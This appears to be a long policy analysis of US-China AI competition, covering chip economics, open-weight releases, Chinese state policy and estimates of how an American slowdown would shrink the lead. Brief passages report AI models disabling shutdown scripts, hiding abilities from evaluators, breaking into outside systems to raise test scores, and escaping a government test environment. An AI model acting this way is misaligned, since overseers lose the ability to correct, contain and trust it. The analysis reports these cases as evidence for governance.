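Deployment pays for chips in the long run, though less in China than in America. Alibaba earned 48.4 billion yuan from AI cloud and computing services in the second quarter of 2026, 45 percent more than a year earlier. Its capital spending was 67.7 billion yuan, which that revenue wouldn't have covered even if it had all been profit. In its first two months, Qwen3.8-Max brought in 8.5 times as much from users as its predecessor but used 12 times as many tokens, so income per token fell by almost 30 percent.

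Some Chinese developers earned more in 20 days early in 2026 than in all of 2025, according to the National Data Administration, though this growth was from a small base. Tencent's Yao Shunyu told the January summit that American businesses are more willing to pay for AI, so many Chinese teams look for customers abroad. Models launched overseas in 2026 cost about 8.7 times as much as Chinese ones on average. The November rule on foreign data centres has also made it harder to use extra income to buy chips.

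Data from users can directly help labs improve their models. Zhipu's Tang Jie told the summit that customers had complained that GLM-4.5 couldn't program a working version of the game Plants vs. Zombies. The lab collected a large number of programming environments, trained the model in them by reinforcement learning, and got better results. Alibaba has built this kind of feedback into its model platform, which uses records of how agents performed to keep improving those agents, according to Zawya's *Alibaba Announces Comprehensive Full-Stack AI Upgrade for the Agentic Era*.

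USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a commission that advises the US Congress, argues more broadly that factories using AI produce proprietary data, which improves the models. It adds that chip controls do little to stop this because such models can run on modest hardware. This could make Chinese manufacturing much stronger, but it would help less with frontier AI, because images of faulty parts don't teach a model to hack, prove theorems or do AI research. Records of programming agents at work are much more useful, but to get those a lab needs perhaps thousands of demanding customers, not 700 million casual ones.

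For the next year or two, deployment will probably slow frontier research more than it speeds it up at the Chinese labs with the worst chip shortages. This could reverse once Chinese factories make chips in large numbers, because labs could then use revenue to buy research compute. American labs are already closer to being able to do that.

### Why labs give away weights, and why some have stopped

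Open weights seem to make the problem worse, since a lab earns nothing from a company that downloads its model and runs it. But releasing them has served other purposes. Lin's team used a model with only 1.8 billion parameters for experiments that needed little compute, and a junior colleague persuaded him to publish it so that students with few chips could finish their degrees. Free models also brought worldwide attention to companies that ChatGPT had overshadowed, and Alibaba hoped to sell cloud services to the developers it attracted. Thorbecke adds that giving models away weakens American companies' attempts to protect their huge investments. Liang values publishing because it gives his researchers a sense of achievement, and he says keeping his team together is the one interest he can't compromise on.

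DeepSeek makes most of its money from businesses that pay to use the models it hosts. Rivals can host the same models, so DeepSeek protects this business by keeping its prices low. Liang said DeepSeek sets prices to recover the cost of its hardware in ten months. According to the leaked transcript, this leaves no profit for others who run its models. The strategy works only for a lab that can serve its model more cheaply than anyone else.

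A model's size also provides some protection. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, which would fill 1.5 terabytes even at four bits each. That is the memory of about 19 H100s. Few customers have that much hardware, so most will pay someone to run the model for them.

Alibaba began keeping its best models closed in September 2025 with Qwen3-Max, according to Jordamøn. By April 2026, Zhipu had also released a closed model, GLM-5-Turbo, and Tencent's and Baidu's flagship models were closed. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributes this to the labs needing money and the state praising open source without paying for it.

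Alibaba has gone back and forth on publishing its best models. In August it promised to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, its best model at the time. In November it kept Qwen4-Max closed and promised only smaller open versions, as The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reports. Moonshot still publishes its flagship, and Liang says DeepSeek won't keep a stronger model for itself. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* attributes Alibaba's earlier closures to company strategy, although officials have since discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models.

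Safety has become another reason for labs to hesitate before publishing weights. In August, Zhipu delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because of the model's hacking abilities. Within days of their release, a developer had posted a version without the built-in safeguards. If more labs keep the weights of their best models private, dangerous capabilities will spread more slowly. The labs will also get more income and data from users, but they will have to find the chips to serve them.

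### Whether diffusion or the frontier decides national power

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks that countries gain far more power from spreading a general-purpose technology through the economy than from having the most advanced version. In *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter, he cites his research on more than ten such technologies, which took a long time to change economies and armies. Electricity transformed armies over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics.

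The delay comes from having to reorganise work. Ding describes three OpenAI engineers who built a product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up bad code written by AI agents, and their main job became designing environments and feedback for those agents. A whole economy or army would need far longer to make such changes.

Ding argues that China has a "diffusion deficit", and points out that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* also considers more than which country has the best model, but it assesses China more favorably. It finds Chinese companies moving quickly on efficient models, worldwide adoption, and AI in physical products such as cars, robots and phones whose assistants can operate other apps. Both assessments can be right, since a country can lead in robots while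 lagging in office software.

Anthropic takes the opposite view of timing, arguing that a government could deploy a new military capability in "weeks, not years". One reader told Ding that dismissing recursive self-improvement was an analytical mistake. Self-improvement could enlarge a small lead, and it could also produce agents able to do much of the reorganising that slowed the adoption of earlier technologies.

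There are early signs of this in China too. Over a month of fully automated runs, Qwen3.8-Max designed training pipelines, checked data, ran experiments and diagnosed errors through 33 cycles. Its score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 40 to 45, according to Philstar's *Alibaba unveils roadmap on full-stack AI strategy* (2026). Five points in a month is substantial, given that the best American model was 18 points ahead of the best Chinese one in November. But repeated tuning can raise a test score more than general ability, and one month of gains doesn't show that they will continue.

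Ding's history is most convincing about productivity, because factories still need sensors, machines and trained staff however capable the model is. It is least convincing about hacking, where a small team could use a new model on the day it gets access.

If Ding is right, America would lose little from a slowdown. Losing six months of a lead matters less when the benefits take ten years to arrive, and American companies could keep deploying existing AI while their labs slowed research. Even if AI spreads slowly, there would still be a case for pacing, because a model can cause harm inside a lab or escape from a test before any business adopts it.

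The same premise can support the opposite conclusion. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* describes a common fear that America is good at the frontier and China is good at everything else, so slowing down would give up America's only advantage. But if adoption is what matters, the natural response is to adopt AI faster at home, which most pacing proposals allow.

If AI-driven research makes being at the frontier decisive, a slowdown would be far more damaging, because a few months lost at the wrong time could be hard to recover. Pacing would also be more valuable, because such rapid progress would leave less time to make the systems safe. China's 500 trillion tokens a day would then matter more because its labs could switch the chips processing them to research than as a sign of economic strength.

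## How Chinese companies and the state might respond

Chip counts don't show whether Chinese labs would make that switch if American labs slowed down. ByteDance and Alibaba are both large, rich technology companies with huge numbers of users. Yet ByteDance forbids its researchers to distil other companies' models, while Anthropic accuses Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it has detected. A model that included only their money and chips would predict the same behaviour from both. The model also has to include what company leaders and officials want, and what might change their minds.

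### What the labs want

Several Chinese lab leaders, including DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng and ByteDance's Zhang Yiming, say they want to do more than keep up. According to AI Under Heaven, Zhipu's Tang Jie thinks Chinese research has made AI models more efficient without developing their underlying principles. He thinks China must now work on the "intelligence ceiling" because he expects smarter models to produce more wealth for each token they process.

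Chinese companies' products look less ambitious. Their versions of new American models and features tend to arrive four to six months after the originals. AI Under Heaven attributes this copying partly to competition inside China, because it is the quickest way to beat a domestic rival to market. ByteDance distilled OpenAI's products before it first banned distilling closed models in 2023.

Some labs are also planning well beyond their current models. Alibaba announced in September that it would develop models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters for longer and more complex tasks, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The announcement is evidence of ambition, but Alibaba would still need the chips to train models that large.

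AI Under Heaven concludes that a slowdown in America may be "no bad thing", because the United States will probably stay ahead as long as Chinese labs feel pressure to copy it. But this assumes that the labs would keep copying when there was less to copy. They might instead put more compute into their own ideas, as Liang and Tang already want. Chinese labs would compete with each other in either case, so a single lab seems unlikely to slow down voluntarily, since it could lose customers to the others.

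### How the state helps and gets in the way

Beijing's published goals for AI are mostly economic. RAND reports that China's government wants a $100 billion AI industry by 2030 that adds more than $1 trillion of value in other industries.

Besides investing in labs, the state gives companies vouchers for computing time. RAND expects this support to speed up Chinese AI, though it credits private companies with most of the progress so far. The amounts are modest by frontier standards. One national fund for AI startups has $8.2 billion, about a sixth of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026.

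Local governments add money but spread it across many places. Provinces compete to become AI hubs, and the Carnegie Endowment found that government venture funds often invest in inland regions where private investors are absent. By March 2023 more than 30 cities were building or planning AI computing centres, according to MERICS's *China’s AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, and the head of the National Data Administration warned against "blind and disorderly" construction. This dispersion helps explain the waste RAND found in how chips are allocated. Local support can increase the number of chips in the country while leaving each lab with too few.

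Officials can also restrict companies directly. A chatbot developer has to register its service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), whose auditors check how the chatbot answers politically sensitive questions. The CAC registered 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 the year before. In 2025, according to reports cited by the Carnegie Endowment, officials in Zhejiang province screened DeepSeek's potential investors and told headhunters to leave its staff alone, and some employees surrendered their passports. Officials can also restrict companies that have moved abroad. Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a startup that had moved from China to Singapore, but the deal was reversed because of a Chinese security review.

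### Four periods of loosening and tightening

The Carnegie Endowment explains Chinese AI policy as a cycle. Leaders loosen the rules and use technology to promote growth when they think China is technologically weak, and they reassert control when they feel strong.

| Period | Conditions | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | China trying to catch up, with steady growth of around 6.5 percent | Heavy investment and little regulation |
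| 2020 to late 2022 | Confidence in Chinese AI, and growth of 8.4 percent in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies, and rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | ChatGPT, American chip controls and a weak economy | Softer rules for generative AI, and a delay to a general AI law |
| Since early 2025 | Confidence after DeepSeek's R1, but a weak economy | Labels for AI-made content and closer control of DeepSeek, with the overall direction uncertain |

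The third period shows how far regulators can back down. In April 2023 the CAC proposed requiring developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all training data and outputs, a standard no lab could have met. Scholars published objections, companies including Baidu lobbied quietly, and the final rules in July were much easier to follow.

If the cycle holds, an American slowdown could lead Beijing to tighten control, because a shrinking American lead would make Chinese leaders more confident, and in the past confidence has led them to do so. This is an inference from only four periods, and the earlier crackdowns targeted online content and the power of big companies, not the capabilities of AI models. The weak economy also gives leaders a reason to leave labs alone. Amodei's plan would make China's response harder to predict, because slower American research might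 make Beijing feel stronger while the plan's tighter chip controls made it feel more vulnerable.

### What changed in 2026

Warnings about losing control of AI have moved from technical documents to speeches by China's leaders. The CAC's first AI safety framework, in 2024, described a future AI that might copy itself and seek power, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* recounts. In June 2026 the premier, Li Qiang, told a conference in Dalian that "serious consequences" could follow if governance failed to keep pace with technology, according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. The following month, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that China must build systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and that AI must always remain "under human control"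 (ChinaTalk's translation).

In September, TC260, the official committee that sets cybersecurity standards, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The Chinese text warns that AI has begun to show a tendency to speed up its own development through recursive self-improvement, and that the speed and direction of this development might exceed what humans can foresee and control. It cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from evaluators, and broke into real outside systems to raise their test scores. It also calls for research into shared rules on catastrophic risks. But the framework's principles make innovation the "first priority" (第一要务), so it is better evidence that officials recognise the danger than that they would accept slower progress to reduce it.

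China's binding rules are narrower. A policy issued in May requires developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* notes that China has not proposed putting independent monitors inside companies, which is the first step in Amodei's plan. China relies on developers' legal duties, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing.

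Beijing has meanwhile moved to control who gets its best models. In July the commerce ministry was discussing limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, counts six that the draft would ban from export and 17 that would need a licence. A frontier model would need one if it met any of three tests:

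- It took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance or use.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found that no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the first threshold, but four had passed the second. In answers reprinted by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), the commerce ministry promised automatic licences for open-source releases and exempted foreign customers who use a model over the internet without receiving its weights.

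The controls therefore look unlikely to end open-weight releases soon. Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, software that helps AI models run more efficiently, though the draft might cover it. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, thinks the immediate aim is to monitor exports, but points out officials could later use the licences to delay or block a release. The draft would also ban exports of some AI systems that generate malicious code, so a Chinese model as good at hacking as Mythos might face much stricter treatment than Kimi K3 did. As of mid-November the catalogue was still a draft, but companies already had to register exports of the listed technologies.

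These export rules give the state more information about the best models and a point at which to intervene, but none of them limits how capable a model may become.

### Three possible responses

Chinese companies and the state might **continue unchanged**, as most public statements suggest. In December, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reported on a Hong Kong forum where Gao Wen, who advises the government on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". Gong Ke, who heads a state-linked AI strategy institute, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that Chinese executives have generally not called for slowing down either.

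Official media see the American debate as an attempt to hold China back. China Daily called the proposals to slow AI "self-serving", according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. The experts quoted in Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026) thought Americans on both sides wanted to contain China.

These reactions came days before a summit with President Trump, in response to an essay that also called for tighter restrictions on Chinese labs. They show that Beijing dislikes Amodei's terms, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do if American labs had already slowed down and asked for nothing in return.

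**China might also slow down.** Its foreign ministry called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control" a day after criticising American "fearmongering", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). Gao would accept restrictions on systems that can exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Amodei wants a similar limit on full recursive self-improvement, so the two sides may disagree less about the most dangerous research than about the overall pace. Chinese officials also have reason to worry about their own country's AI, because the Chinese model Kimi K3 got past the restrictions of a British government test environment in August.

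China might also slow its releases without deciding to slow its research. In one of ChinaTalk's scenarios, a lab gives a Mythos-level model to ministries and trusted companies first, and officials keep evaluating it because nobody wants the blame for releasing it. One contributor gave this kind of staged release a 65 percent chance, and two others gave it 45 percent. A fourth thought the state would more likely keep such a model secret. These estimates are about how China would handle a dangerous model, not how it would respond to an American slowdown, but they suggest that outsiders could easily mistake a delayed release for slower research.

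**Chinese labs and the state might mobilise to overtake America.** The evidence includes the DeepSeek researcher who felt he had to join the arms race and the lab leaders' wish to surpass America. Labs could start without state help by moving chips from serving customers to research. A larger effort would have a precedent in "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the state programme that produced China's first nuclear weapons and satellite. MERICS quotes Zhang Yunquan, a computer scientist and political adviser, who said in 2024 that too many competing models had scattered the country's compute. He wanted the state to organise teams as it had for that programme.

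The main argument against a state takeover is that China's AI companies have succeeded under private ownership. The ChinaTalk contributor who favoured staged release thinks Xi learned from the crackdown on technology companies that the state can't be relied on for the breakthroughs needed at the frontier. He expects tighter regulation and minority state investment instead of a takeover.

The evidence suggests that official policy would at first stay the same while some labs pushed harder on their own, because labs can reassign chips in days but ministries usually take months to agree on a policy. The state's next step would probably depend on how long the slowdown lasted and whether Beijing believed it was real. Officials could also combine responses, such as restricting releases while paying for faster research.

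The table gives signs that might distinguish them. These are inferences from past behaviour, and no one has tested them.

| Response | Early signs | Possible confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Continue unchanged | Research spending and the growth of new models stay on trend | The November chip rule could slow releases even if labs' plans haven't changed |
| Slow down as well | Binding limits on training or on AI-run research, with penalties for labs that break them | Officials may delay a release while research continues |
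| Mobilise | Labs ration their chatbots, one lab gets most new chips, and leading researchers stop publishing | Prices also rise with ordinary demand, and DeepSeek's staff already faced travel limits |

### Could Beijing pool the country's compute?

The AI Futures Project's forecast assumed that China would gather two thirds of its chips into one project. ChinaTalk's spring count found about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China. Two thirds of that would be 1.2 million, about as many as SpaceX has at Colossus 2 and 15 times as many as Huawei has at Horinger.

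The pool would still give a leading Chinese lab 7.5 to 20 times as much compute, if that lab has 60,000 to 160,000 H100-equivalents. If incompatible chips and slow connections wasted half of that advantage, the remaining compute would eventually be worth six to eleven months of progress, at the Institute for Progress's rate of 3.25 months for each doubling. This is a rough upper estimate, because the rate comes from labs that built up their compute over years and the project would need time to use its new chips well. Pooling could nevertheless matter as much as distillation.

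China has been trying to share compute since at least 2021, when the government launched a national computing network. One part of the network, which can combine different kinds of chip, links computing centres and supercomputers so that users can draw on them like a public utility. Peng Cheng Laboratory, which Gao directs, runs this part with Huawei. The authorities wanted the network running by 2025, but RAND described it as still under construction in the middle of that year. MERICS doubted that companies would share compute with their rivals.

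Most research compute goes to experiments, which can run in different cities, so a scattered pool would still be useful. The project would also need one large cluster for its final training runs, engineers who could make several kinds of software work together, and enough authority to take chips from paying customers.

Beijing could order companies to cooperate, but it has a better record of blocking their plans. Making Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei build a model together would be much harder than halting Ant Group's stock market listing, as Beijing did at the last minute in 2020. Directing new chips to one project would be easier than collecting existing ones. If the project got two thirds of Huawei's projected output for 2026, it would gain the equivalent of about 590,000 H100s in a year. A large pool of chips therefore seems possible within a year or two, but probably not within a six-month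 slowdown.

Outsiders might not recognise the project at first. A single site with 1.2 million H100-equivalents would need at least 1.3 gigawatts, and satellites could see the cooling equipment. But if the state reserved space in dozens of existing data centres, the buildings would look the same. ChinaTalk notes that satellite images don't show which chips are inside or how heavily their owners use them. It adds that China has kept much larger projects secret, including industrial cities under Mao.

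It would be harder to hide what the other labs had lost. Chatbots would slow down or cost more, and companies that had given up their chips would release fewer models. Foreign analysts would probably notice these changes well before they could estimate the size of the project.

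## What happens to the lead if the United States slows down

The usual argument against pacing is that Chinese labs would eventually pass American ones by continuing at their present speed, even without a secret national project. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, as concluding from his own estimate of the lead that "every month counts".

### If China's speed stays the same

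On this view, the number of months until Chinese labs draw level is

$$T = \frac{L}{s_C - s_A}$$

where *L* is the lead in months, and *s*<sub>C</sub> and *s*<sub>A</sub> are the speeds of Chinese and American progress as multiples of today's speed. If the lead is seven months, American labs run at half speed and Chinese labs don't change, *T* is 7 ÷ 0.5, or 14 months. If American labs stopped completely, it would be seven months. So unless Chinese labs speed up, a slowdown can't use up more than one month of lead per month, and six months at half speed would cost only three.

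The assumption that China's speed wouldn't change is doubtful. MTS Live's *America First*, a newsletter article from August 2026, points out that some of the people who warn about China overtaking also say that Chinese models copy from American ones, which would mean that an American slowdown also slows China. The article describes this as speculation. Testing it would require measuring how much of each Chinese release derives from American models, which nobody has done.

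In Li Gan's equation, a follower advances through its own research and by closing part of the gap each month, so how soon Chinese labs catch up depends on how much of their progress comes from their own research. With the same seven-month lead and the United States at the same half speed, they catch up in 14 months if their own research supplies all their progress, and in about 19 if it supplies three quarters. If it supplies half or less, they never fully catch up, because the leader is still moving at least as fast as they could alone.

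### Limits on compute or methods

ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis considers two kinds of American slowdown. In the first, the government or the labs limit the compute used for frontier research or the use of AI to automate it. ChinaTalk concludes that this would erase a sizable part of the American lead, but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so a lab that gives up a large share of its chips falls back less than the size of the cut suggests. Chinese labs also have too few chips to take full advantage of the slowdown.

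Limits on methods are harder to assess. One AI Futures Project proposal would let labs use AI in their research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. An American model of that age is roughly as good as the best Chinese model today, so American researchers would have AI assistants about as capable as China's, though they could run many more copies. But if American labs kept releasing their newest models, Chinese researchers could use them and would have better assistants than the American labs' own researchers. This limit would work better if labs also delayed their releases, and ChinaTalk notes that the two can be combined.

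### Delayed releases

ChinaTalk's second case is a longer wait between finishing a model and releasing it. American regulation seems to be moving toward such delays, though they aren't pacing. Suppose copying American models puts Chinese labs about six months ahead of where they would otherwise be. If American labs hold each model back for an extra six months, Chinese labs have to wait about six months longer to learn from it. ChinaTalk therefore expects delays to preserve the true gap and perhaps widen it. MTS Live similarly argues that slower public releases needn't slow progress inside American labs by much.

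The gap between public models would probably shrink first. Chinese labs would still be learning from models already on sale and releasing new models of their own. If they are seven months behind the best public model when American releases stop for six months, they could come within about a month of it before the lack of new American models slowed them down. Anyone watching public benchmarks might think the United States had given up its lead.

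Delays also affect only copying that requires access to a finished model. Research ideas would still leak, and data companies would still sell last year's training environments cheaply. American labs would lose revenue, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors. Delays would also do little to reduce dangers that arise before release, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

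The value of a delay depends on how much Chinese labs can still learn from released models. They can learn less if the new defences against distillation hold, but ChinaTalk gives some reasons to think the defences won't fully hold. A grey market of "transfer stations" resells access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some of these resellers also sell their users' prompts and the model's answers as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from only a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved greatly when trained on the reconstructions.

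### What a compute cut might cost

The table illustrates how the lead would change if American frontier compute were cut while Chinese compute stayed the same. It uses IFP's estimates that compute gives the United States a 13-month lead, at 3.25 months per doubling, and that China recovers 6.5 months through distillation. Neither IFP nor ChinaTalk published this calculation.

| American frontier compute | Lead from compute alone (months) | Lead left if following is always worth 6.5 months | Lead left if following always recovers half |
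|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 13 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Cut to a half | 9.75 | 3.25 | 4.9 |
| Cut to a quarter | 6.5 | 0 | 3.25 |

The first rule makes sense if distillation works like having four times as many chips, because it is then worth the same 6.5 months whatever the leader's advantage. But a student model gains little from copying a model that is barely better, which favours the second rule. The first rule must also fail at some point. If American labs cut their compute to an eighth, the rule would put Chinese labs more than three months ahead purely from copying models worse than their own.

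The rules also imply different speeds for Chinese labs. If American labs start with a lead of 6.5 months and slow to half speed, Chinese labs would catch up in 13 months under the first rule. Under the second, they would slow to three quarters of their present speed and take 26 months.

Current data don't show which rule is more accurate, because both give the same result at today's compute ratio and that ratio has not changed enough to test them. In April, Anson Ho of Epoch AI tentatively judged that the overall compute gap had stayed about the same over time, and that this was why the capability gap had too. This is uncertain because Epoch has better data on the compute used for individual models than on labs' total compute budgets.

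The November rule on rented chips probably won't settle the matter either. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented clusters provide about a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models. If Chinese labs lost all of that, a US compute advantage of 16 to 1 would become 24 to 1. The lead would grow from 6.5 months to 8.4 under the first rule and to about 7.5 under the second. The one-month difference between these predictions is smaller than the disagreement between existing measurements of the lead, and the new distillation defences would affect the lead at the same time.

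The starting numbers are also disputed. Dan Wang, in Hoover Institution's *America and China*, puts the national compute ratio at roughly 7 to 1. Parrack puts it at 9 to 1, but estimates that one leading American lab has only about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. At IFP's rate, a ratio of 3.5 to 1 would produce a lead of less than six months, which is too short to explain even the measured lead. Either that ratio is too low or each doubling of compute adds more to the lead than IFP's rate implies. Astral Codex Ten estimates that a tenfold advantage adds one to two years, or 3.6 to 7.2 months per doubling. At that rate, halving American compute would shorten the lead by up to twice as much as the table shows.

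Some proposals are also much stricter than a halving. The AI Futures Project's example of a compute limit would let labs use no more than 5 percent of their compute to make models more capable. If a lab now uses half its compute for that, the limit would be a tenfold cut. At IFP's rate, this would eventually set the United States back by nearly 11 months, which is more than most estimates of its whole lead. ChinaTalk's conclusion that the United States would probably keep its lead is therefore more convincing for moderate limits, or for severe ones that last only a few months.

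### What the arithmetic leaves out

A compute cut would take time to affect released models. Labs would have to stop or shrink training runs, and already finished models would keep coming out for months. The lead would then shrink gradually, because American labs would keep their existing models while Chinese labs got closer to matching them. Chinese labs could also learn from those models throughout the early months. A short slowdown might therefore reduce the lead by nearly as much as the common intuition predicts, while a longer one would reduce it by less per month as Chinese labs ran out of new things to copy.

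The table also holds China's chips fixed. At IFP's rate, doubling Chinese compute shortens the American lead exactly as much as halving American compute does, so an American limit that froze research compute would reduce the lead by more each year as Huawei's output grew. American policy also affects how fast China's compute grows. In ChinaTalk's model of the rental rule, every ten percentage points of rented compute the rule actually stops would delay the growth of China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The model's main uncertainty is enforcement, since the exemption for recommender systems could become a large loophole and chips already reach Chinese companies through intermediaries.

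Those months measure the delay in compute, and ChinaTalk warns that the capability gap is probably narrower. Even if the rule stopped all rentals, the calculation above suggests a gain of one or two months of capability, which would offset only part of the loss from halving American compute.

The biggest omission may be algorithmic progress. IFP's rate reflects a period in which algorithms improved quickly and spread from lab to lab. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and compute grows 2.2-fold, each doubling of compute is worth about 3.2 months of lead. If algorithmic progress slowed to threefold a year, each doubling would be worth about 4.4 months, because a lab with fewer chips would have to wait longer for better methods to make up the difference.

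Labs also use compute to find better algorithms, so a cut in compute could slow progress for as long as it lasted. Parrack estimates that a lab with 3.5 times as much compute does research only about 1.9 times as fast, because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. By that relation, a lab with half the research compute would do research about 30 percent more slowly and lose three to four months of progress a year. The loss after one year is close to IFP's 3.25 months. After two years it is twice as large, whereas a simple conversion from chips to months counts the loss only once.

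By the same relation, if Chinese labs responded to an American slowdown by doubling their research compute, for instance by reassigning chips that serve users, their research would speed up by about 40 percent. If American labs were working at half speed, Chinese labs would then close a seven-month gap in about eight months instead of 14.

Parrack adds that pacing might slow American labs less than it appears to, because rushing causes setbacks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations that its agents may have misbehaved on their systems. This is a plausible argument for a modest slowdown, but avoiding such setbacks can't make up for a tenfold cut in compute, and nobody knows how many of them a slower lab would have avoided.

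### Recursive self-improvement

All these estimates assume that AI progress continues at roughly its present speed. If AI systems took over most of the research, a lead of a few months could become much more valuable, or China could suddenly erase it.

The lead could grow if AI systems do most of the research at AI labs. A lab could then use some of its chips to run AI researchers and the rest to test their ideas. American labs have more chips, so they would have more of these researchers, and theirs would also be better. Ho thinks this could widen the capability gap even if the compute ratio stayed the same.

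If self-improvement made American research four times as fast, a seven-month lead would contain 28 months of progress at today's speed, though Chinese labs would still be seven months behind on the calendar. Copying would also become less useful, because in the three months or so that a Chinese lab needs to train a model with a known method, the American lab would make another year of progress at today's speed.

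The AI Futures Project's forecasts imply, however, that chips would quickly become the bottleneck. The side with more chips would still have an advantage, but its lead in research speed would be smaller than its lead in chips. If research speed rises with roughly the square root of compute, as Parrack's figures imply, a lab with a sixteenth of its rival's compute could do research at a quarter of its rival's speed using equally good models.

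Theft is the simplest way for a follower to catch up suddenly. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take much or all of it overnight by stealing weights or copying secrets. If a stolen model can do research, a thief with enough chips can also use it as additional research staff. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China steals both algorithms and model weights but never fully closes the gap because it lacks compute. The project also thinks strict security would slow American research, since many researchers would quit if they had to work on an isolated military base without phones. Labs that had already decided to slow down could accept that delay more easily, which is one reason Parrack thinks pacing could protect the lead.

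Pacing could give China another way to catch up. Suppose American labs stop just before AI can carry out research on its own, and Chinese labs reach the same point seven months later and continue. If Chinese research then ran four times as fast as today, Chinese labs would make a year's progress every three months while the American labs stood still. A six-month slowdown long before that point might shorten the American lead by three months, but the same slowdown at that point could eliminate it.

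Parrack argues that American labs could recover from a mistake by using their larger supply of chips. A lab doing research 1.9 times as fast as its rival gains 0.9 months of lead every month, so it could rebuild a seven-month lead from parity in about eight months. This works only if the Americans notice in time and are willing to speed up again, and if China hasn't started self-improvement first. It also depends on China's chips staying divided among its labs, because a national project that gave one lab several times more compute would eliminate a 3.5-fold American advantage in compute.

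Chinese labs might also struggle to lead once they had nothing left to copy. AI Under Heaven compares them to the Soviet chip industry, whose engineers were told to copy a smuggled American microchip exactly, and which never caught up. But a copied chip couldn't design a better one by itself, while an AI model that can do research could help a Chinese lab make its own discoveries, even if the lab had built the model largely by copying. The comparison is therefore weaker when AI can do research, which is also when overtaking would matter most.

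It is unclear how soon any of this will matter. In April, Ho thought that AI had sped up AI research noticeably but not enough to change the competition. By September, Amodei believed it was making progress drastically faster. Fist and colleagues find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but are less sure how much this will accelerate capabilities. Their version of pacing would set thresholds for when automated research becomes dangerous, then encourage companies to move resources to safer work.

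American labs are better placed than Chinese ones to gain from self-improvement, as long as they keep their weights secure and don't stop while Chinese labs continue. Some people in Washington see self-improvement as a way to get a big enough lead to slow down comfortably, and Qian lists it with export controls and anti-distillation measures as the usual ideas for widening the gap. But a country that followed this plan would have to go through the most dangerous part of AI development at full speed before it could slow down.

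### Which unknowns matter most

If American labs ran at half speed and nothing else changed, a seven-month American lead would last 14 months. The table ranks the unknowns by how much each could change that figure, without considering how likely the extremes are. Its figures are rough calculations from the estimates above, changing one unknown at a time.

| Rank | Unknown | How long the lead might last |
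|---|---|---|
| 1 | When AI begins to do most AI research, and which side gets there first | A few months if only China goes ahead; the lead could grow if American labs benefit first |
| 2 | Whether China steals the weights of a frontier model | The lead could end at once, at any speed |
| 3 | How Chinese labs and the state respond | About 8 months if labs double their research compute, less if the state successfully pools chips, and indefinitely if China slows down equally |
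| 4 | How much Chinese progress depends on following American labs | 14 months if none of it does, and indefinitely if at least half does |
| 5 | How long the true lead is today | 8 months if it is really four months, and 18 if it is nine |
| 6 | How much a compute cut slows research, for labs that halve their research compute | 14 months if speed also halves, and about 24 if it falls by 30 percent |
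| 7 | Whether the rule on rented chips works | 14 months if it has no effect, and up to about 18 if it stops all rentals |

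## How large a lead is enough to slow down alone

Even if someone resolved every one of those unknowns, officials would still have to decide how much of the lead they were willing to lose. Amodei would give up all of it if necessary, but no more. President Trump and several of his current and former advisers treat any lost month as costly. Amodei's argument has three steps:

1. A Chinese lead in AI would be gravely dangerous.
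2. Slowing down uses up the American lead.
3. So the United States and other democracies can slow down by no more than that lead.

Trump's side accepts the first two steps and draws a stricter conclusion. Amodei's conclusion also requires that losing part of a lead does little harm as long as some of it remains.

### How dangerous a Chinese lead would be

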